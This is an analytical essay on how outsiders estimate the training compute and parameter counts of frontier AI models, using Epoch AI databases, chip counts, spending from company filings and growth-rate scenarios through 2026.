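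Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026) treats a similar pattern as a real change. The research firm finds that parameter counts in frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. It attributes much of the slowdown to AI agents, which get part of their performance from using other software. This may explain why developers would want smaller models, but it doesn't establish the size of models whose parameter counts are secret.

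Outside guesses for closed models are much higher than one trillion parameters. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Nesov suggests about three trillion for Claude Opus 4 and perhaps ten trillion for Mythos, a larger Anthropic model that was about to appear in April 2026. He also cites Elon Musk's claim that xAI was training models with six and ten trillion. If the largest models went from one trillion to ten trillion in three years, their parameter counts more than doubled every year while the published record stayed flat.

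Nesov's essay also gives a reason the models that remain visible might level off. Chinese developers, who publish many of the largest open models, have tended to design for servers that efficiently run models of up to about one trillion parameters. The plateau could therefore reflect the hardware open developers use, even if closed developers have moved to larger systems.

Some of the slowdown was probably real. tmychow notes that most frontier models after GPT-4 were smaller, because developers had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Parameter counts may have fallen for a while and then risen sharply, and the published figures would show neither change.

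Training compute did not flatten at the same time, partly because analysts could still estimate it after developers stopped reporting it. But as more models are left without an estimate, compute can plateau in the same way. The maximum recorded by Epoch AI has not risen since Grok 4 in July 2025.

### GPT-5 and the closed models of 2026

OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much compute for each full generation of GPT as for the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

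Epoch's explanation is that RL had become a cheaper way to improve a model than more pretraining. Applying RL to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic's coding models. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also found that final training runs accounted for a minority of such spending at all three companies it compared, so a smaller final run is compatible with a larger research effort.

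GPT-5 is the best evidence that a model with no compute estimate is not always a record-breaking one. Even if it used almost as much compute as GPT-4.5, which Epoch later put at 2.1e26 FLOP, that was less than half of what growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have reached by then. Leaving GPT-5 out therefore removes a point that would have pulled the trend down. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but an ordinary line fit cannot use this upper limit because it needs a specific number. Statistical methods for censored data could use it, since they accept upper and lower limits as well as exact values.

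Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch. That means growth of less than 1.6x a year. Over the same period, Epoch put growth among the models with the most compute at 5x a year. These rates can differ because the models with the most compute were not always the best. Epoch estimated at the time that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, but the model did not clearly beat its rivals. A trend for the ten models with the most compute can therefore miss a long slowdown among the models people consider the frontier.

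Epoch expected the pause to end and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Checking that prediction would require a compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

For other closed models of 2026, there are a few outside guesses. Greenblatt first put Mythos at around 1e27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute, and then lowered this to perhaps 5e26. Nesov calculated 1.3e27 for a model of that generation:

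4e20 FLOP/s × three months × 0.4 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

The speed is for about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, using 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov's later essay gives the same 1.3e27 for what is "probably Mythos 5" and possibly GPT-5.5, but he appears to be reusing his own estimate, so this is not a second piece of evidence. Anthropic confirmed none of the inputs, and an estimate like this would be Speculative under Epoch's rules. With 16-bit arithmetic and a two-month run, the same chips would give only about 4e26.

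Even so, the guesses suggest that compute for the most capable models may have grown slowly for two and a half years and then jumped within months, a pattern missing from the database. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6e25 FLOP. If Mythos used between 5e26 and 1.3e27 FLOP, it used at least eight times as much as most of the leading models that Epoch described in September 2025.

### A slower history and a faster one

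The recorded figures since GPT-4 are compatible with two quite different growth rates. The table extends Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 at the measured rate of 5x and at the two rates that a threefold drift could make look like 5x.

| Date | Largest run with a figure (FLOP) | Growing 3.5x a year | Growing 5x a year | Growing 7.2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1e25 | 2.1e25 | 2.1e25 | 2.1e25 |
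| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 5e25 | 7e25 | 9e25 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3, 3.5e26 | 2.3e26 | 4.6e26 | 9e26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 4e26 | 9e26 | 2e27 |
| April 2026 | None newer | 1e27 | 3e27 | 9e27 |

All three paths stay within the 90% range given by each estimate's confidence label. Even at 7.2x a year, the path is only 2.7 times the estimate for Grok-3, which Epoch labels Confident, and about four times the estimate for Grok 4, which it labels Speculative.

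In the slower history, growth fell to about 3.5x a year after GPT-4 as developers moved effort into post-training. In that case, estimates showing faster recent growth were too high because analysts mistook better methods for more compute or assumed too much utilization. The largest runs would have reached about 1e27 FLOP by April 2026, between Greenblatt's revised guess and Nesov's estimate.

For the faster history to be true, the errors would have to go in the opposite direction. Analysts would have underestimated recent runs by missing longer training, 8-bit arithmetic or RL, or the database would be missing the largest runs. Someone would have trained a model with about 9e27 FLOP, 18 times the recorded maximum, by April 2026.

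The data also fit uneven growth, which could have continued at 5x until mid-2025 and then nearly stopped, or slowed after GPT-4 and accelerated sharply in 2026. We can't tell these possibilities apart from the database because it has no recorded figure above Grok 4's.

The slower history is more plausible than the faster one, although both are consistent with the labels. The recorded values are closer to the 3.5x path, and outside guesses for 2026 are far from 9e27. Hardware also makes the faster path difficult. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the largest training system of 2026 at about 1e21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, a run of 9e27 FLOP would occupy that entire system for more than eight months, or more than four in 8-bit, and would have to finish by April. The 3e27 FLOP on the 5x path would take about three months in 16-bit, so hardware limits alone do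 not rule out the headline rate.

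## Whether chip counts and spending can stand in for model estimates

Outsiders can estimate a developer's computing resources even when it keeps its training runs secret, because satellites photograph data centres and companies seeking investment have to report their spending. One proposal is therefore to track each developer's total computing power and compute budget, and to use growth in those totals as a substitute for growth in the compute used for individual training runs.

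Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the most detailed series of this kind, covers five developers. It counts every chip a developer uses for research, training or inference (running finished models for users), whether owned or rented. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e.

### How Epoch counts a developer's chips

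Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI has disclosed capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch gives a 90% chance that these figures cover computing equipment alone and a 10% chance that they also include cooling and the rest of the building. It splits each year's added power among chip types in proportion to Nvidia's sales, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation, then divides each share by the power one chip of that type needs.

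Epoch repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median for December 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Google has disclosed nothing similar for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million of them running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind uses about 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run its Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Epoch says the shares involve "significant guesswork".

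| Developer | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range, December 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI estimate of Anthropic's power |
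| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | The known size of its data centres |

These ranges are far narrower than those for individual models. The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind and less than 1.8 times for OpenAI. The ratio is 10 for a training run labelled Confident and 1,000 for one labelled Speculative.

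Growth in a total can be uncertain even when the range for the total is narrow. DeepMind's estimated total rose 3.8x during 2025, but Epoch's range for December 2024 is wide, at 214,000 to 775,000. If the errors in the two years are unrelated, growth could have been from 1.7x to 8.3x. The errors are probably related, because Epoch based its 2024 guess about DeepMind's share on its 2025 guess. The narrower growth range that results depends on the assumption that the share changed little.

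OpenAI's growth is better documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at about 17x in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, or 4.1x a year. If OpenAI's power figures all included cooling, every year's total would be too high by about the same factor, without affecting the growth rate. Rounding matters more, because OpenAI's 0.2 GW for 2023 could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which by itself would allow growth of 3.7x to 4.8x a year.

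Epoch also estimated OpenAI's chips from its reported cloud spending and typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, within about 6% of the estimate from power, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from power. The spending method therefore implies growth of 3.2x during 2025, while the power method implies 4.5x. Both growth rates fit within Epoch's ranges, but over one year they differ by as much as the slowdowns analysts want to detect.

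### What spending adds

Spending figures are more recent and sometimes come directly from the company. Compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic published much of the recent data when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's compute bill grew 3.8x, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. In an amended filing that covers nine months of each year, compute and infrastructure expenses rose 329%, to 4.3 times the 2025 level, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

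Converting spending into computing power requires knowing the price per operation, even when the spending figure is exact. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but hourly rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 because of strong demand. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled, it bought about 5.2x as much compute at the historical rate of improvement, but only 3.1x as much if it paid 30% more per operation.

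Anthropic probably paid both short-term and multiyear prices. It secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) says cost significantly more than multiyear deals. Comparing companies by spending is also difficult. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated year-end power capacity was about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests explanations including cheaper chips, growth late in the year and different accounting.

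### From a developer's chips to one run

To get from a developer's total to a single run, the hardware formula needs one more term, the share of the chips that the run uses:

compute of a run = chips × share used × duration × utilization × speed per chip

The chip counts supply only the first term and a theoretical value for the last, which follows from the choice of unit. Epoch does not model how heavily the chips are used.

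Take an invented developer with 400,000 H100s. It trains its largest model on a quarter of them for 90 days at 40% utilization. In 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 has a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, the run uses

400,000 × 0.25 × 90 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 9.89e14 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

A year later the developer has 1.6 million H100s. The table shows its next largest run if only the share changes.

| Share of chips used | Compute of the run (FLOP) | Growth in the largest run |
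|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5e27 | 8x |
| 25% | 1.2e27 | 4x |
| 12.5% | 6.2e26 | 2x |
| 6.25% | 3.1e26 | None |

An outsider with a perfect chip count would record 4x growth in every row. Halving the run's length would have the same effect as halving its share of the chips.

Developers change how they divide their hardware. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, although GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. In late 2024, Meta announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000. That was about 13% of the chips Epoch attributes to Meta's AI laboratory at the time. While its compute bill nearly quadrupled, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring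 revenues* (2026) reports.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's computing power has grown roughly fourfold a year, similar to the 4–5x trend for frontier training runs, but that data on closed models after early 2025 is limited. The two rates would match if final training runs used a constant share of the hardware. The match can't show that the share stayed constant, because data on the recent runs needed for the comparison is missing.

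### How much of the budget goes to the final run

Analysts could convert totals into runs if they knew how the final run's share had changed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share for three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had disclosed their research and development (R&D) compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly took compute figures from Epoch's database and converted them into dollars:

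cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These percentages combine all of a company's final runs, so its largest run took a smaller share.

This is good evidence that most R&D compute goes elsewhere, since final runs would still be in the minority even if the estimates were far off. It is much weaker as a conversion factor. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose undisclosed training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The percentages also measure money rather than operations. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments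 do, so they account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The bigger difficulty is that the check is circular, because Denain and Wu calculated the shares from compute estimates for individual models. Multiplying a budget by one of these shares largely recovers those estimates. If Epoch's figure for a run were double the true value, the run's share would be doubled too, and the two figures would still match. Each company also has data for only one period, so any change in its share is unknown.

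Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. A developer's priorities can evidently shift a good deal in a year. But Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not separate training from research, so the filing doesn't show whether the largest training run's share rose or fell.

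### What hardware can rule out

A training run can't use more chips than the developer has, so chip counts put an upper limit on its size. This limit is most useful when a developer's hardware is well documented but its model is not, as with Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It estimates that xAI had 100,000 H100-generation chips running in Memphis from September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025.

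If xAI had used all of them for Grok 4 and the earlier training built into it, up to the release in July 2025, the total at 40% utilization would have been about 1.6e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.2e27 in 8-bit. Rented chips might add another quarter. The upper limit is therefore about eight times Epoch's recorded 5e26, well below the 31 times that a Speculative label allows. The lower limit does not change, because xAI could have used far fewer chips.

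OpenAI's chip total is also evidence against the history in which training compute grew 7.2x a year and the largest run reached about 9e27 FLOP by April 2026. At 40% utilization, a run that large would have taken five months in 16-bit arithmetic, or two and a half in 8-bit, on every chip OpenAI had at the end of 2025, leaving none for customers or experiments.

Chip counts could also reveal a collapse in inputs. If a developer uses 10% of its annual chip-time for its largest run and can't spare more than half, that share can grow at most fivefold. If the largest run grew 5x a year and the developer added no computing power, the share would reach its limit in one year. If computing power grew 3x a year, this would take a little over three years. A stall in chip supply would therefore soon limit the largest runs, but slower growth in supply might not affect them for years.

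Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world total.

Growth in chip counts doesn't set a minimum for growth in training compute. A company can quadruple its chips every year without ever training a larger model, because it can use the added chips to serve customers and run experiments. Chip counts and spending are therefore more useful for ruling out extreme acceleration than for detecting a slowdown in the largest runs.

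### Whether total R&D compute is the better measure

One reply is that the largest training run no longer deserves so much attention. Most of the cost of a new model comes from finding out what works, and a competitor that learns the answer can skip many of the experiments. Epoch AI treats both frontier training compute and total R&D compute as crucial to improving AI. If developers have moved effort from one large run to many smaller ones, total R&D compute may track progress more closely than any single run does.

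This argument is persuasive for questions about how fast the field is advancing or who can afford to compete. It does not help with legal thresholds for particular models, or with research on how a model's abilities depend on its own training compute. A forecaster who switches measures also needs to change the rest of the forecast, because a relationship fitted to single training runs may not hold for whole budgets.

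R&D compute is also harder to observe than total compute. Epoch AI says OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. R&D spending in 2024 was about $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion cloud bill, or roughly 74%. If OpenAI divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, its R&D capacity grew about 3x during 2025 while its total capacity grew 4.5x. At Anthropic, by the Tom's Hardware estimates, spending on training, research and internal use instead grew faster than the total, rising about 4.9x between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

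### What one confirmed figure would add

A published compute total for a recent frontier training run would address errors shared across estimates more directly than any chip count, because analysts could compare it with their existing estimate. Part of any difference would be specific to that model, and part would come from assumptions that also affect estimates for other models.

A simple calculation shows how much they could learn. Assume that by the end of a three-year period the shared error could be up to a factor of three in either direction, with 90% confidence. That is a standard deviation of 0.29 OOM. Assume also that each estimate has an independent error of 0.30 OOM, the size that a Confident label implies. If both follow bell curves, the standard deviation of the shared error after one confirmation is

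0.29 × 0.30 / √(0.29² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.21 OOM

The table converts this into growth rates, assuming that the confirmed figures match the estimates on average.

| Confirmed figures | Remaining shared error (90%) | True growth behind a measured 5x |
|---|---|---|
| None | within 3x | 3.5x to 7.2x |
| One frontier run | within 2.2x | 3.8x to 6.5x |
| Four frontier runs | within 1.7x | 4.2x to 5.9x |

If the published figure were twice the estimate, analysts should multiply their other recent estimates by about 1.4 under these assumptions, rather than double them, because some of the error may be specific to that model. If the model's independent error is as large as a Speculative label allows, a single confirmation would barely reduce the shared error, leaving it at about 2.9x. The comparison works only if Epoch made the estimate by its usual methods before the disclosure and kept a record of it.

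A confirmed compute figure for a model would be useful even if Epoch had never estimated that model, because the largest training run must have used at least that much. If a model released in April 2026 was confirmed to have used 1e27 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is right, then the compute used in the largest run has grown at least 3.5x a year since GPT-4. Company filings are the most likely source of such a figure, and Denain and Wu call them the best source they have found, but Anthropic's filing gives only spending, not the compute used in any run.

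Confirmed figures for smaller open-weight models are easier to get and test some of the same assumptions, such as the counting formula and the usual allowance for idle chips. They can't test guesses about how long OpenAI trains its models, which precision it uses or how efficiently it turns compute into benchmark scores. If half the variance of the shared error is common to open and closed models, unlimited confirmed open-weight figures would only reduce the shared error for closed models to about 2.2x, which a single confirmed frontier run would also do.

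Differences in scale and hardware make the comparison harder still. OpenAI's R&D compute budget in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's over roughly comparable periods. Denain and Wu assumed that the two Chinese developers used H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections between chips. They therefore assumed 15–35% utilization for pretraining, which is lower than Epoch's database normally uses. A confirmed utilization figure from such a cluster would be weak evidence of OpenAI's utilization on its newer chips.
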